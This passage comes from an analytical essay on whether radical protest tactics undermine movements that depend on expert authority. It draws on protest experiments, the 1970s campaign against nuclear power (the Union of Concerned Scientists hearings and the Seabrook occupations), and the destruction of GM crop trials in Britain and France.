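To test the claim, researchers would have to compare climate with causes that people can judge for themselves. *The activist's dilemma* (Feinberg, Willer and Kovacheff, 2020) studied several of these, including animal rights, opposition to abortion and opposition to Donald Trump. In all six experiments, participants supported a movement less when its activists used extreme tactics such as blocking highways or vandalising property. In five, dislike of the tactics also reduced support for the movement's central cause.

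| Study | Cause | Effect on the wider movement or its moderates | Effect on support for the cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feinberg and colleagues | Animal rights, abortion, Trump and others | Movement lost support | Lower in five of six experiments |
| Simpson and colleagues | Animal rights | Moderates gained slightly | No change |
| Simpson and colleagues | Climate | Moderates gained slightly | No change |
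| Joly and colleagues | Climate | No change for Fridays for Future | No change |
| Nylund and colleagues | Climate | No loss for the wider movement | No loss, and more concern |

Based on these results, the climate cause looks more resistant to harm from radical tactics than causes that depend less on experts. If that pattern were real, the claim would be backwards, as in case B of the invented figures.

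But the rows on animal rights show that results can differ even between studies of the same cause. Dislike of extreme tactics reduced support for the cause in most of Feinberg and colleagues' experiments but not in Simpson and colleagues', although two of the researchers worked on both studies. Participants in the study by Simpson and colleagues always read about a moderate group too, which may have reminded them that they could favour better treatment of animals without siding with people who threw entrails at meat trucks. So when studies of different causes get different results, the causes may not be the reason.

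The best available comparison comes from Simpson and colleagues, who used almost the same design for animal rights and climate and recruited both samples from the same online panel. Animal rights depends less on experts, because anyone can watch a film of a factory farm and decide whether it is cruel. Among the 1,116 participants in the animal rights experiment, radical tactics raised support for the moderate group from 5.01 to 5.25 out of 7. This gain and the one in the climate experiment were both small (d = 0.14).

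The difference between the two causes is therefore almost exactly zero, but with samples of this size the margin of error is about 0.15 in either direction. The claim could be true or false, because the data are compatible both with no difference and with a radical flank that helped animal rights moderates and did nothing for climate moderates.

Even a precise difference would be hard to interpret, because the causes also differ in other ways:

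- **Existing agreement.** Most people already accept that climate change is a problem, while opinion on abortion is deeply divided and many people who dislike cruelty to animals still eat meat.
- **Partisanship.** Opposition to Trump is partisan by definition. Climate is highly partisan in the United States but less so in Britain, where most of the Conservative voters in Berglund and colleagues' survey thought it important.
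- **Familiarity.** People who have heard about a cause for decades have less to learn from another protest, good or bad.
- **Tactics.** In the animal rights experiment by Simpson and colleagues, activists doused trucks in blood and some advocated violence against farmers. In the climate experiment they threw stones and bottles. Joly's activists only sat in a street.
- **Personal cost.** Giving up meat is a change that a reader could make tonight, but most climate policies ask for action by governments and companies first.

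Social Change Lab also worked with Apollo Academic Surveys to collect academics' views on protest. In the questionnaire, *Expert survey on social movements and protest*, which had a deadline of May 2023, respondents judged how effective disruptive protest might be for four types of issue. The types varied in public awareness and public support, with these examples:

| | Low public support | High public support |
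|---|---|---|
| **Low awareness** | Farmed animals | Traffic safety |
| **High awareness** | Vaccine opposition | Climate change |

Vaccine opposition and climate change fall into different categories in the survey, although both concern facts that most people can't check. An academic who thought disruption worked better for climate than for vaccine opposition might be judging by how popular each cause is or by which side the experts are on. The survey can therefore show what scholars think about popularity and awareness, but not whether they think a cause's reliance on experts matters.

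### The missing experiment

A good test would use a single invented cause, such as the one about the dam, so that no participant already had an opinion on it. All participants would read about the campaign to drain the reservoir, the petition from the campaign's moderate members, and the owners' statement that the dam is safe. The researchers would then vary two things at random.

Participants would be given one of two reasons to believe in the danger. Half would read that three engineers had tested the foundations and found them weak. The other half would watch a film of water coming through the wall. It should be a film because people who read a report of a leak would just be trusting the reporter instead of the engineers. Beforehand, the researchers would test both versions on other people and adjust them until they were about equally convincing.

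Half of each group would also read about the radicals' blockade of the sluice gates, in which no engineers took part. The description would be the same word for word, whichever evidence people had seen.

Participants would then say how likely they thought the dam was to be unsafe, how much they trusted engineers who study dams, and whether they would sign the moderates' petition. The petition answers would give E for each version of the cause, and the other answers would help explain any difference. If trust in engineers fell in both versions but belief in the danger fell only among people who had relied on the engineers, lost trust would probably have caused the loss of support.

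If support instead fell by the same amount in both versions, as in case A, the claim would be false. If support fell among people who relied on the engineers but their trust in the engineers stayed the same, the claim would be true but would need a different explanation.

The experiment would have to be large. Researchers need about 1,600 people to have an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect as small as the one Simpson and colleagues found. To have the same chance of detecting a difference of that size between two effects, they need about 6,400. With 1,400 people, they could reliably detect only a difference about twice as large. This is one reason a real difference between causes could have gone unnoticed so far.

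Researchers could make the test more realistic by adding versions. In one, the dam's owners would tell reporters that the engineers and the blockaders belong to the same campaign. In another, the engineers would publicly criticise the blockade, as the moderates did in the Austrian experiment. Researchers could also ask some participants again a week later to see whether they had forgotten which residents did what.

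An experiment about a made-up dam still can't reproduce years of news coverage. The easiest improvement would be to add a question about trust in climate scientists to the next survey that questions the same people before and after a major protest. Social Change Lab's respondents answered 19 numbered questions, many with several parts. One more would have shown whether the people who heard most about the M25 blockade came to trust climate scientists less.

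## What did the Union of Concerned Scientists and the Clamshell Alliance do for the campaign against nuclear power?

Most Britons already accepted what climate scientists said when Just Stop Oil climbed onto the M25 gantries. American opponents of nuclear power in the 1970s lacked that advantage, because most of the public wanted more reactors, as did the federal agency that funded much of the country's reactor research. Judging whether a reactor was safe also required predicting how steam and water would behave inside a broken one, which few people outside the industry could do. If radical tactics are especially harmful to causes that rely on experts, they should have harmed this one.

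The campaign against nuclear power had moderates and radicals working about 40 miles apart. The Union of Concerned Scientists (UCS), in Cambridge, Massachusetts, wrote technical reports and questioned engineers at official hearings. The Clamshell Alliance led thousands of people onto the construction site of a nuclear plant in Seabrook, a small town on the New Hampshire coast.

### A group that began with a strike

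UCS grew out of a protest. In December 1968, two graduate students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) showed the physicist Kurt Gottfried a proclamation calling for a strike against military research. EBSCO's *Union of Concerned Scientists Is Founded* describes how Gottfried reworked it into a statement that senior professors would sign. On 4 March 1969, students and staff stopped research for a day and held a teach-in. The group that emerged wrote about missile defence, chemical weapons and air pollution in Boston.

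The Union of Concerned Scientists (UCS) became involved with nuclear reactors through Daniel Ford, who had just graduated from Harvard in economics. In the spring of 1971, Ford noticed that the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which both promoted and regulated nuclear power, had given the public 30 days to request a hearing on the new Pilgrim reactor at Plymouth, Massachusetts. UCS invited him to organise its case and filed a petition hours before the deadline. The fullest account of what followed is *Challenging the Atomic Energy Commission on Nuclear Reactor Safety*, a chapter written soon after the events. It is sympathetic to UCS but quotes the hearing transcripts at length.

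### How a reactor could melt

The core of a typical reactor held about a hundred tons of uranium in tens of thousands of thin metal rods. Water flowing between the rods carried off heat to make electricity and kept the metal at about 600°F. If a large pipe broke and the water escaped, the chain reaction would stop, but radioactive material would still give off enough heat to melt the fuel. An emergency core-cooling system therefore had to flood the core with fresh water within about a minute. If that system failed, the molten fuel could burn through the steel vessel within an hour and through the concrete floor within about a day.

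Engineers had designed these systems almost entirely from simplified computer calculations. When the AEC's contractor tested a small model in Idaho in late 1970, escaping steam swept the emergency water out through the same break that had drained the model. The model was too crude to prove that a real system would fail. But the computer programs had predicted that the water would reach the core, and the AEC was relying on similar programs for real reactors.

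Until then, opponents had argued at licensing hearings about routine low-level radiation and warm water in rivers, because they lacked a respectable technical basis for their fear of a catastrophe. UCS provided one in July 1971, when it published a report on the failed tests. The report also scaled up a 1957 AEC study to the larger reactors of the day, and concluded that a release of radioactive gas at night could kill people up to 75 miles downwind. NBC and CBS covered the report that evening.

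Only one person at UCS had much experience with reactors, a nuclear engineer who soon went back to full-time teaching. Henry Kendall, an MIT physicist who became the group's main technical expert, later admitted that he had been unsure how the two main types of reactor differed. But UCS only had to find a weak point in the AEC's reasoning, not match everything the AEC knew.

It found one in the Interim Criteria, the rules for emergency cooling that the AEC had issued in June 1971. In writing them, the AEC assumed that the core would keep its shape after losing its water. But in experiments at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, fuel rods had swelled, buckled and burst at temperatures hundreds of degrees below the maximum the rules allowed. Swollen rods could block the channels through which the emergency water had to flow. The AEC cancelled funding for these experiments in the same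 month it issued the rules.

Ford, Kendall and a colleague visited Oak Ridge that November and found that its scientists largely agreed with them. The laboratory's associate director, Donald Trauger, then explained to the AEC why he had let them in. He cited the group's technical publication and its "professional integrity", and reported that Kendall was using the laboratory's data properly. An agency can easily withdraw this kind of access, yet UCS obtained it less than three years after the research strike, which apparently hadn't counted against the group.

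### The hearings of 1972 and 1973

Doubts about emergency cooling were holding up licences for individual reactors, so the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) began a national hearing on the subject in January 1972. Ford and Kendall's *Assessment of Emergency Core Cooling Systems* (1974) lists AEC staff, four reactor manufacturers and a consortium of 18 utilities on one side, and 60 citizens' groups, with UCS as their "technical arm", on the other. The hearing board's members were AEC employees.

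Industry lawyers tried to keep Ford from questioning witnesses because he had never studied physics at college. One board member called him an "instant expert". The board let him go ahead provisionally, since the citizens' groups said they had nobody better. (Kendall had to teach.)

Ford and the groups' lawyer, Myron Cherry, made their case mostly out of what the AEC's own people had written or would admit:

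- Morris Rosen and Robert Colmar, who reviewed reactor systems for the AEC, had objected to the whole logic of the rules weeks before the AEC issued them. Colmar told the hearing that they were "a triumph of hope over reason".
- P. L. Rittenhouse, the Oak Ridge metallurgist whose experiments had lost their funding, testified that many colleagues shared his doubts. When Cherry asked him to back this up, he read out 28 names.
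- J. Curtis Haire, who managed safety research in Idaho, agreed that the AEC's reactor division censored his laboratory's reports, partly to avoid having to answer questions from the public.
- Milton Shaw, who ran that division, defended the rules but couldn't name a single document that he had consulted for his testimony.

Kendall testified in August 1972 and survived almost two weeks of cross-examination. A lawyer for Westinghouse said he would test Kendall's knowledge of 24 technical disciplines, but gave up after two. Kendall freely agreed that the Oak Ridge engineers knew more about emergency cooling than he did, but he said "they are not heard", whereas he could speak without risking his job.

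UCS was therefore asking the public to trust its own physicist and also reactor specialists whom the AEC had employed or funded. Rosen and Rittenhouse played a similar part to the government inspector in the dam example, who had no link to the campaign and could restore a resident's confidence after a protest. A listener who discounted everything Ford said because he seemed like an activist would still have their testimony to consider.

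The practical results were mixed. In the autumn of 1972, during the hearing, the AEC told its local boards to ignore emergency cooling and go ahead with licensing 17 plants. Kendall concluded that the hearing had mainly served to get the question out of the way. The final rules of December 1973 were only slightly stricter, and he called the changes largely "cosmetic". But in 1973 the AEC took safety research on ordinary reactors away from Shaw, who resigned within weeks, and the consumer advocate Ralph Nader joined the campaign after studying the hearing record. In 1975, under Congress's reorganisation of the AEC, a separate Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) took over reactor regulation.

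### Two MIT professors and a very small number

The government's best answer to its critics was the Reactor Safety Study. Norman Rasmussen, a professor of nuclear engineering at MIT, led it for the AEC. His team published a draft in August 1974 and the final version in October 1975. To try to calculate the chance of a catastrophe that had never happened, they broke it down into smaller failures.

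Suppose a large pipe breaks once in 1,000 years of operating a reactor, and emergency cooling fails once in every 100 times it is needed. If the failures are independent, both will happen at once every 100,000 years. But an earthquake might break the pipe and also damage the cooling pumps. If cooling fails half the time when the pipe breaks, the accident will happen once in 2,000 years, or 50 times as often. The estimate therefore depends heavily on whether the analysts have thought of everything that could cause both failures at once.

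The final study put the chance of a core melting at about one in 20,000 per reactor per year. With 100 reactors operating, that would mean one meltdown every 200 years on average. The study estimated that most meltdowns would kill few people or none, and that 100 reactors would cause an accident with 1,000 or more deaths about once in a million years, about as often as a meteorite would kill that many.

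UCS attacked the study while it was still a draft. In November 1974, Kendall and Sidney Moglewer, an analyst at the aircraft company McDonnell Douglas, submitted a critique on behalf of UCS and the Sierra Club, an environmental group. They put the risk of a reactor accident in the early 1980s at over 400 times the draft's estimate, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Union of Concerned Scientists Criticizes AEC Safety Report* (1974). UCS later published a longer review, *The Risks of Nuclear Power Reactors* (1977).

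Newspaper readers thus saw two MIT professors give estimates of the same danger that differed by a factor of hundreds. Counting how many scientists supported each side wouldn't have helped them much. In January 1975, the physicist Hans Bethe and more than 30 other prominent scientists declared that the country had no reasonable alternative to more nuclear power. That August, UCS released a declaration by about 2,300 scientists calling for a drastic cut in reactor construction. These public disagreements began a year before anyone occupied Seabrook, so the occupations can't have caused the damage they did to experts' authority.

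Regulators eventually accepted part of the criticism. In 1978, a review group under the physicist Harold Lewis found that the study's methods were useful but that it had greatly understated the uncertainty in its figures. The NRC withdrew its endorsement of the study's summary in January 1979, two months before the accident at Three Mile Island. By then, mass arrests at Seabrook had been in the news for almost two years.

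### Occupying Seabrook

The Clamshell Alliance got the idea of occupying plant sites from West Germany, where 28,000 people had forced their way onto the site of a planned nuclear plant at Wyhl in 1975 and stayed for over a year. Some of the alliance's founders had already fought a plant in Montague, Massachusetts, where one of them toppled a weather tower in 1974 and turned himself in. Downey (1986) traces the alliance's history in *Ideology and the Clamshell Identity*, drawing partly on Clamshell meetings he attended as a researcher in 1978 and 1979.

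Activists founded the Clamshell Alliance in July 1976, soon after the government approved construction at Seabrook. On 1 August, 18 New Hampshire residents walked down the railway tracks to the site, and police arrested them for trespassing. Three weeks later, police arrested 180 people there. At the end of April 1977, about 2,000 people occupied the site, and police arrested 1,414 of them by Downey's count. Hundreds refused to pay bail, so the state had to hold them in National Guard armouries. After two weeks, the governor gave in and released them on favourable terms.

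Everyone who joined an occupation first had to attend five to seven hours of training in nonviolence. Occupiers belonged to affinity groups, usually of five to 20 people, who planned together and looked after one another at the site. The alliance made decisions by consensus, so a single objection could block a proposal. At meetings, a "vibes-watcher" monitored the mood and whether men were doing all the talking. Activists elsewhere founded three dozen similar alliances within a year.

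The alliance also made its own technical case. Its study committees spent months researching meltdowns, radiation, waste and the economics of reactors, and published pamphlets on almost every reported worst-case scenario. Downey thought these claims were its most important ones, since Americans treated science as the final authority on facts. But the alliance used them to support a wider argument, that companies and the government were imposing nuclear power on communities without their consent. People could agree with that without any technical knowledge, so the radicals made the cause depend less on experts than UCS did.

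### The legal rally and the split

By May 1978, more than 5,000 people had trained for another occupation. Tom Rath, New Hampshire's attorney general, then offered the alliance a legal rally at the site if everyone agreed to leave afterwards. The offer appealed to local supporters. According to NH Radical History's *Clamshell Alliance*, an account by a former staff member, some residents had received threats for planning to let occupiers camp on their land. The alliance's coordinating committee accepted the offer without seeking consensus from the local groups.

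About 20,000 people came to the rally in June, many of whom would never have joined an illegal occupation. The Dickinsonian, a student newspaper in Pennsylvania, reported that the state had put the protesters in a garbage dump. Members who wanted an occupation accused the committee of elitism. In January 1979, delegates considered 55 proposals and passed none. In March, after a weekend of talks, they agreed that a 90 percent majority could settle a hopeless deadlock.

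But this didn't resolve the quarrel over tactics. In June, one faction proposed to cut the fences at Seabrook and wear helmets and gas masks. Other members thought this was violent or would provoke the police, and the faction left to form the Coalition for Direct Action at Seabrook. When about 3,000 people tried to enter the site in October 1979, 400 police drove them back with water cannon, tear gas and clubs. An attempt by 1,800 people in May 1980 also failed. The former staff member recalls that people now sympathised more with the state than with the demonstrators.

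The Clamshell Alliance had become the moderate wing of the Seabrook protests, and it was collapsing. Its internal quarrels explain the decline better than the coalition's tactics or a loss of public interest in the cause. A Clamshell rally in June 1979, four months before the coalition first went to the fences, drew only a few hundred people and left the alliance deep in debt. The cause was still popular that September, when a rally against nuclear power in New York attracted almost 200,000 people.

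### How the two groups dealt with each other

A radical flank can damage a moderate group's credibility only if people connect the two. Williams, in *Political Legitimacy and the Dynamics of Anti-Nuclear Protest in America*, notes that most scholars sort opponents of nuclear power into an institutional camp, which included UCS, and an extra-institutional camp of direct-action groups. Histories of one group often leave out the other. EBSCO's account of UCS doesn't mention the Clamshell Alliance, and NH Radical History's account of the alliance doesn't mention UCS. These omissions are only weak evidence that the groups kept apart, because people from both could easily have spoken at the same events without a short history recording it.

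They did disagree about strategy. According to Downey, the direct-action groups argued that working through hearings and courts had failed to stop even one plant. A campaigner who had watched the AEC license 17 reactors during its own safety hearing might well have agreed. Williams cites the sociologist John Campbell, who argued that opponents turned to direct action because they could easily enter local licensing hearings but had little access to national policymaking. If he's right, the experts' limited success was part of the reason some opponents became radical.

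The plant's supporters fiercely denounced the occupiers. According to the Clamshell Alliance's *Mainstream Media* (2025), *The Manchester Union-Leader*, the state's largest newspaper, portrayed the alliance as communist and terrorist. Before the 1977 occupation, the paper cited unnamed police sources saying that members were prepared "to die on the site". An officer of the Public Service Company of New Hampshire, the utility building the plant, advised colleagues in a public relations journal to counter activists with images of closed factories and sad children instead of facts.

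None of these attacks mentions the scientists. Opponents of UCS made different criticisms, and had started years earlier. In 1972, they said that Ford was unqualified and that Kendall was out of his depth. Other critics objected to the group's name because only about a fifth of its members were physical scientists. Kendall replied that UCS was open about who its supporters were and circulated its statements among scientists before publishing them. The industry could have made all of these criticisms even if nobody had ever trespassed at Seabrook.

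Officials don't seem to have shut UCS out because of the occupations, either. It advised the investigations into Three Mile Island in 1979, after three years of arrests at Seabrook. The occupations may still have reduced its access, because officials might have consulted UCS more without them. But UCS's advisory role is hard to reconcile with the idea that radicals always make a technical cause lose its access to officials.

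A story from Arnie Alpert, who was working in the Clamshell office when the accident happened, shows a less obvious harm. In *Seasoned Clams back on the menu*, he remembers a national news agency phoning for a comment. The resulting article said, roughly, that the physicist Edward Teller thought nuclear power was safe and Arnie Alpert of the Clamshell Alliance thought it wasn't. Alpert remembers this happily as a grassroots movement being taken seriously, but a reader who went by credentials would have sided with Teller. The occupations had made the Clamshell office an obvious place for a reporter to call, but Kendall would have been a more even match for Teller. Radicals can weaken a technical case in the news by speaking in the experts' place, even if nobody trusts the experts any less.

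### What the public thought

The Clamshell Alliance's *Clam Media* says the organisers knew from the start that how the public saw them would affect how it saw nuclear energy. The alliance also claims much of the credit for making the issue well known. In 1976, people in New Hampshire who saw a "No Nukes" bumper sticker would ask what a nuke was, but by 1978 most knew.

Local people seem to have viewed the protesters fairly favourably. Katz and Hunt's *Nonviolent Protest and Third Party Public Opinion* (1984) reports a telephone survey of 144 people around Seabrook, conducted in the two weeks after the legal rally of June 1978. Thirty-eight percent opposed the plant, 28.5 percent favoured it and most of the rest were neutral. Three-quarters thought the alliance had a legitimate grievance. Fifty-eight percent thought its recent actions had helped its cause, and 17 percent thought they had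 hurt it.

People who saw the protest as more legitimate were more likely to oppose the plant (r = 0.42). Katz and Hunt took this as evidence that the protest had changed minds. But they had no survey from before the rally, and someone who already disliked the plant would naturally think better of people protesting against it. A third of the people they called refused to take part. The survey also came straight after the alliance had agreed to obey the law, so it measured the reputation of a radical group at a time when it was avoiding radical tactics.

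National polls from the period measured opinion of nuclear power, not of scientists. The figures below are percentages for and against building more nuclear plants.

| Date | Poll | For | Against |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1975 | Harris | 63 | 19 |
| July 1977 | CBS News and *The New York Times* | 69 | 21 |
| Autumn 1978 | Harris | 57 | 31 |
| April 1979 | Harris | 47 | 45 |
| April 1979 | CBS News and *The New York Times* | 46 | 41 |

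The two polls worded their questions differently, so each is best compared with its own earlier results. In the Harris polls, opposition rose by 12 points between 1975 and 1978, the years of the first occupations, and by another 14 in the few months that included Three Mile Island. In the CBS poll of July 1977, two months after the detained protesters had left the armouries, supporters of new plants still outnumbered opponents by more than three to one.

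The Harris figures make it unlikely that the occupations caused a large national backlash in favour of nuclear power, but they don't show that the occupations caused the rise in opposition. In 1976, voters in California and several other states also voted on proposals to restrict nuclear power, and both sides campaigned heavily. Opposition might have risen faster if the protesters had stayed off the site.

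Lawful campaigning hadn't done well on its own. In June 1976, the month before activists founded the Clamshell Alliance, Californians rejected Proposition 15 by about two to one. The measure would have stopped new plants and begun to phase out existing ones. Clouatre (2022), in *Antinuclear movement of the 1970s*, treats that defeat as a sign that the movement had little public support, and thinks it gained little ground until Three Mile Island.

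On 28 March 1979, a valve at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania stuck open and let cooling water escape. Emergency cooling started automatically, but the operators misread their instruments and cut it back. About half the core melted, though little radiation escaped. UCS had argued for years about a different kind of accident, one that began with a broken pipe, and the emergency cooling at Three Mile Island failed more because of human error than because of steam. Still, Americans who had been unable to judge between Rasmussen and Kendall could understand this failure without help from either man.

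Press coverage had begun to change before the accident. The sociologists William Gamson and Andre Modigliani (1989) studied decades of coverage of nuclear power in television news, newsmagazines, cartoons and opinion columns. Until the 1970s, nearly all of it treated nuclear power as a symbol of technological progress. After that, journalists also used other interpretations, such as that the technology was out of control or that the industry had escaped public accountability. Gamson and Modigliani didn't claim that coverage determined what people thought. People also drew on their own experience and on conversations, so it is hard to attribute a change in the polls to one protest or one scientist on the evening news.

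### Why utilities stopped ordering reactors

American utilities ordered about 40 reactors in 1973, 28 in 1974 and only four in 1975. The boom had ended by 1975, a year before the Clamshell Alliance formed. Utilities ordered a handful more up to 1978 and then none for decades, and they eventually cancelled every reactor ordered after 1973.

Slower growth in demand for electricity explains much of the nuclear industry's decline. Before the 1973 oil crisis, Americans' use of electricity grew by about 7 percent a year, which doubles it every ten years. At 3 percent a year, doubling takes about 23 years, so a utility that planned for the faster rate would have far too many plants on order. Interest rates and construction costs rose at the same time. *The origins of the protest movement against nuclear power* argues that the industry's decline produced the protests, because the political and business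 leaders who rushed to rescue the industry made themselves a visible target, above all at Seabrook.

Protest could still raise a plant's cost by delaying it. Suppose a utility has borrowed $3 billion at 10 percent interest for a plant that can't yet sell electricity. A weekend's occupation would cost it less than $2 million in interest, while a four-year delay would cost at least $1.2 billion. The occupations could therefore do serious financial damage only if they led to much longer delays.

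Seabrook did suffer such delays. The utility planned to build two reactors for about $1 billion. It cancelled one in 1984, went bankrupt in 1988 and opened the other in 1990, at a cost of more than $6 billion. Early on, construction stopped while regulators and courts argued over the effect of the plant's cooling water on marine life, a case that the Seacoast Anti-Pollution League and other moderate groups had pressed through official channels. The longest delay came after workers finished the reactor in 1986, because the NRC had required evacuation plans since Three Mile Island and neighbouring Massachusetts refused to cooperate. In a newsletter published by ECOLOGIA (1990), the Clamshell Alliance complained that the federal government had overruled Massachusetts and accepted a bankrupt company's evacuation plan.

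The dispute over electricity bills probably hurt the utility more than the trespassing did. In 1978, Hugh Gallen won the governorship largely by opposing rate increases to pay for the plant, and he later signed a law that stopped the utility from charging customers for a reactor that wasn't yet running. The Clamshell Alliance had also campaigned against the increases, as had many other people. The cost to customers was one of the movement's most effective arguments in New Hampshire, and voters could understand it without help from experts.

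### How much credit do the protesters deserve?

Scholars have disagreed about this partly because they studied different things. The historian Brian Balogh ends his account in *Chain Reaction* (1991) in 1975, and argues that disputes among government experts, at first private, spread to wider audiences and gave outside critics the technical arguments they needed. The emergency-cooling hearings fit that account closely. The scientists did their most important work before the occupations began, so the occupations couldn't have spoiled it.

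Barbara Epstein, who studied the direct-action movement in *Political Protest and Cultural Revolution* (1991), was more interested in what the Clamshell Alliance created. She saw it as the start of a new kind of nonviolent politics that later movements copied, although its devotion to consensus made it hard to settle disagreements over strategy. An alliance can succeed in that way without changing public opinion on reactor safety.

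Steven Barkan and Downey disagreed about why the alliance held back from more disruptive tactics. As Downey summarises him, Barkan argued in 1979 that the alliance had too few people to threaten real disruption and so needed public support. It chose milder tactics to win that support, which weakened its unity. Downey replied that a crowd of 20,000 could have been very disruptive if its members had been willing to use violence. In Downey's view, they refused because they saw themselves as an egalitarian community, the opposite of the industry they were fighting. If Barkan was right, the activists feared that more radical tactics would put the public off, but on Downey's account they would have avoided violence even if it had been popular.

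The closest thing to a controlled comparison is James Jasper's *Nuclear Politics* (1990), which compares the United States, France and Sweden. All three had nuclear programmes and movements against them in the 1970s. France kept building reactors rapidly, while American utilities stopped ordering them. Jasper attributed the difference mainly to political leaders' beliefs and the institutions through which they acted, and much less to protest.

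UCS was still advising investigators after three years of occupations at Seabrook, so the case disproves the claim that radicals always ruin the standing of a movement's experts. But it can't show how UCS would have done without the occupations, which is what E measures, or that a technical cause gained or lost more than another kind of cause would have.

Like Seabrook, the Shoreham plant on Long Island, New York, drew a large protest, with hundreds of arrests in June 1979, and faced a fight over evacuation after Three Mile Island. Seabrook eventually opened, but Shoreham never opened commercially, even though its owner finished building it. Either case alone could mislead readers about whether civil disobedience stops reactors, because the plants also differed in political support. New York's governor, Mario Cuomo, opposed opening Shoreham and negotiated its closure, while John Sununu, New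 Hampshire's governor for most of the 1980s, wanted Seabrook to open.

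## Do radical tactics hurt movements that oppose the expert consensus?

Opponents of the Seabrook plant could quote physicists from MIT, but people who campaign against vaccines or genetically modified (GM) crops have far fewer experts to quote. Most specialists think that the GM foods on sale are as safe to eat as other food, and that routine vaccines prevent much more harm than they cause. If radical tactics harm a movement by making people distrust its experts, they should do little harm to a movement with hardly any experts.

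Both movements have given outsiders plenty to object to. Activists have destroyed hundreds of GM field trials. In August 2025, a man who blamed a Covid vaccine for his illness fired on the headquarters of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC).

### Why doubt may be enough

A campaign against a new food can succeed by making people uneasy, but a climate campaign has to convince them so firmly that they will accept new taxes or replace their boilers.

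The formula from the dam example shows the difference. Suppose a shopper thinks there is a 20 percent chance that a new GM food is harmful, and hears experts call it safe. If she thinks the experts are 80 percent likely to be reliable, and that unreliable ones would have called it safe half the time, her estimate falls to 2.7 percent. If she thinks they are only 60 percent likely to be reliable, it falls to 5.9 percent. She still thinks the food is almost certainly harmless, but if ordinary food costs the same, a 6 percent chance of harm is a good reason to buy the ordinary food. A climate campaign would get little support from a voter who thought there was a 6 percent chance that the scientists were right.

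Ministers can behave like this shopper. A minister who is unsure about a new crop can ask for another study, which keeps the crop out of the fields in the meantime. If the doubt is about global warming, power stations go on burning coal while the minister waits for the study. Delay helps those who want to keep things as they are, as opponents of a new technology usually do. Vaccine critics mostly lack this advantage because they want governments to change long-standing policies, but where the law lets parents refuse vaccines, a parent who has doubts can act on them at once.

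The argument for an asymmetry is that radical tactics should hurt a movement that invokes the expert consensus more than one that opposes it, because the first has more expert trust to lose and needs more of it.

But a raid on a GM field is more likely to make the shopper distrust the raiders than the plant breeders. Suppose a dissenting scientist has told her that the food is harmful, and she gave him a 30 percent chance of being reliable. His warning would have raised her estimate of the chance of harm from 2.7 to 4.9 percent. If activists who share his view wreck a field and she lowers his chance of being reliable to 10 percent, her estimate drops to 3.3 percent. It falls by less than two points, compared with 19 in the engineer's town, because she never relied much on the dissenter. Even that drop could matter, since a shopper who avoids any food with more than a 4 percent chance of harm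 would now buy this one.

### Scientists who dissent

Movements that oppose a consensus work hard to find such scientists. In August 1998, the biochemist Árpád Pusztai said on British television that GM potatoes had stunted the growth of laboratory rats and weakened their immune systems. His institute suspended him, and the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of sciences, later judged the work flawed. Opponents of GM food treated him as a whistleblower. In 2012, the French biologist Gilles-Éric Séralini published photographs of rats that had eaten GM maize and developed large tumours. The journal retracted his paper the next year, but the photographs still circulate.

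Vaccine critics had a British doctor on their side, Andrew Wakefield, whose 1998 paper on 12 children suggested a link between autism and the vaccine against measles, mumps and rubella. *The Lancet* retracted the paper in 2010, and the medical regulator struck him off the register. Many of his supporters took the punishment as proof that he had threatened powerful interests.

A movement that went to such trouble over these three men must have some use for experts. It needs only a few, though, because one scientist on television can make a question look open. Official criticism may do these scientists little harm among people who already believe them, because those supporters expect the authorities to persecute dissenters.

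Radical tactics can still deprive a movement of academic allies. In May 2011, activists broke into a trial of GM potatoes at Wetteren in Belgium and damaged part of it. The university in Leuven dismissed Barbara Van Dyck, a researcher who had publicly defended the action. Her dismissal could have discouraged other academics with doubts about GM crops from speaking up.

Radicals who oppose a consensus can also benefit from stopping experts from collecting evidence, which would not help climate activists. *GM Research Vandalized in Europe* (2010), published by ISAAA, an organisation that promotes biotech crops, counts more than 70 attacks on publicly funded GM research in Germany, Britain, France and Switzerland. Most hit field tests designed to assess safety. If nobody can finish a safety test, the question stays open, whatever people think of the attackers.

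### Pulling up crops in Britain and France

Scientists insert genes into GM crops, for instance to make the plants survive weedkiller or produce their own insecticide. Companies have to test the crops outdoors before selling them in the European Union, and activists in Britain and France began destroying the tests in 1997. Doherty and Hayes (2012) compare the two campaigns in *Tactics, Traditions, and Opportunities*.

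In Britain, most of the raiders were small anarchist groups who had spent the previous years fighting new roads. They usually came at night and left unseen. By the end of 1998 they had damaged 40 small trial sites, and they damaged another 70 in 1999. They also tried to be funny. One group in Fife left large X shapes in the fields and sent out a press release written as if from aliens. When the government started farm-scale trials in 1999, activists attacked those too, and by 2003 they claimed to have damaged or destroyed 91 of the 476 trials.

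In the most famous British raid, carried out in daylight on 26 July 1999, Greenpeace's executive director, Peter Melchett, and 27 supporters cut down part of a crop of GM maize at Lyng in Norfolk and sealed it in bags. The following April, a jury acquitted them of theft but couldn't agree on a charge of criminal damage. A second jury cleared them of that charge in September, according to Farmers Weekly's *GM campaigners cleared of damage* (2000). The Independent's *Greenpeace GM crop attack declared legal* reports that the jurors accepted their "lawful excuse" defence that they needed to protect other property from the maize's pollen.

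The president of the National Farmers' Union called the verdict "perverse", according to Farmers Weekly's *Farm leader's fury at GM trial verdict* (2000). The Irish Times' *Group cleared of GM crop damage* reports that a government spokesman said the farm trials would continue. Although twelve jurors applying a legal test aren't a representative sample of the public, they cleared the defendants after hearing about an admitted act of destruction for two weeks.

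The French campaign was more public and much better organised. José Bové and other members of the Confédération paysanne, a left-wing farmers' union, led the early raids. In 2003, activists launched the Faucheurs volontaires (volunteer reapers), and some 7,000 people eventually signed its charter of nonviolent civil disobedience. They pulled up plants with their hands and feet, and often gave the police a list of their names. At one raid in 2007, activists planned to dump the maize at a Monsanto factory, and the police asked them to snap the stalks so that the plants wouldn't spread pollen on the way. French courts were harsher than British ones, and many activists received substantial fines or suspended prison sentences.

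In September 2003, 1,400 scientists and researchers signed a petition complaining that activists had destroyed half of that summer's French trials. Activists also destroyed about half of the trials in each of the next four summers.

### What kept GM crops out of Europe?

Doherty and Hayes call both campaigns successful "by any yardstick". Britain has never grown a GM crop commercially, and France suspended the licence for MON810 maize, its only commercial GM crop, in January 2008. The EU approved no new GM products between October 1998 and May 2004, a halt known as the de facto moratorium because no law required it.

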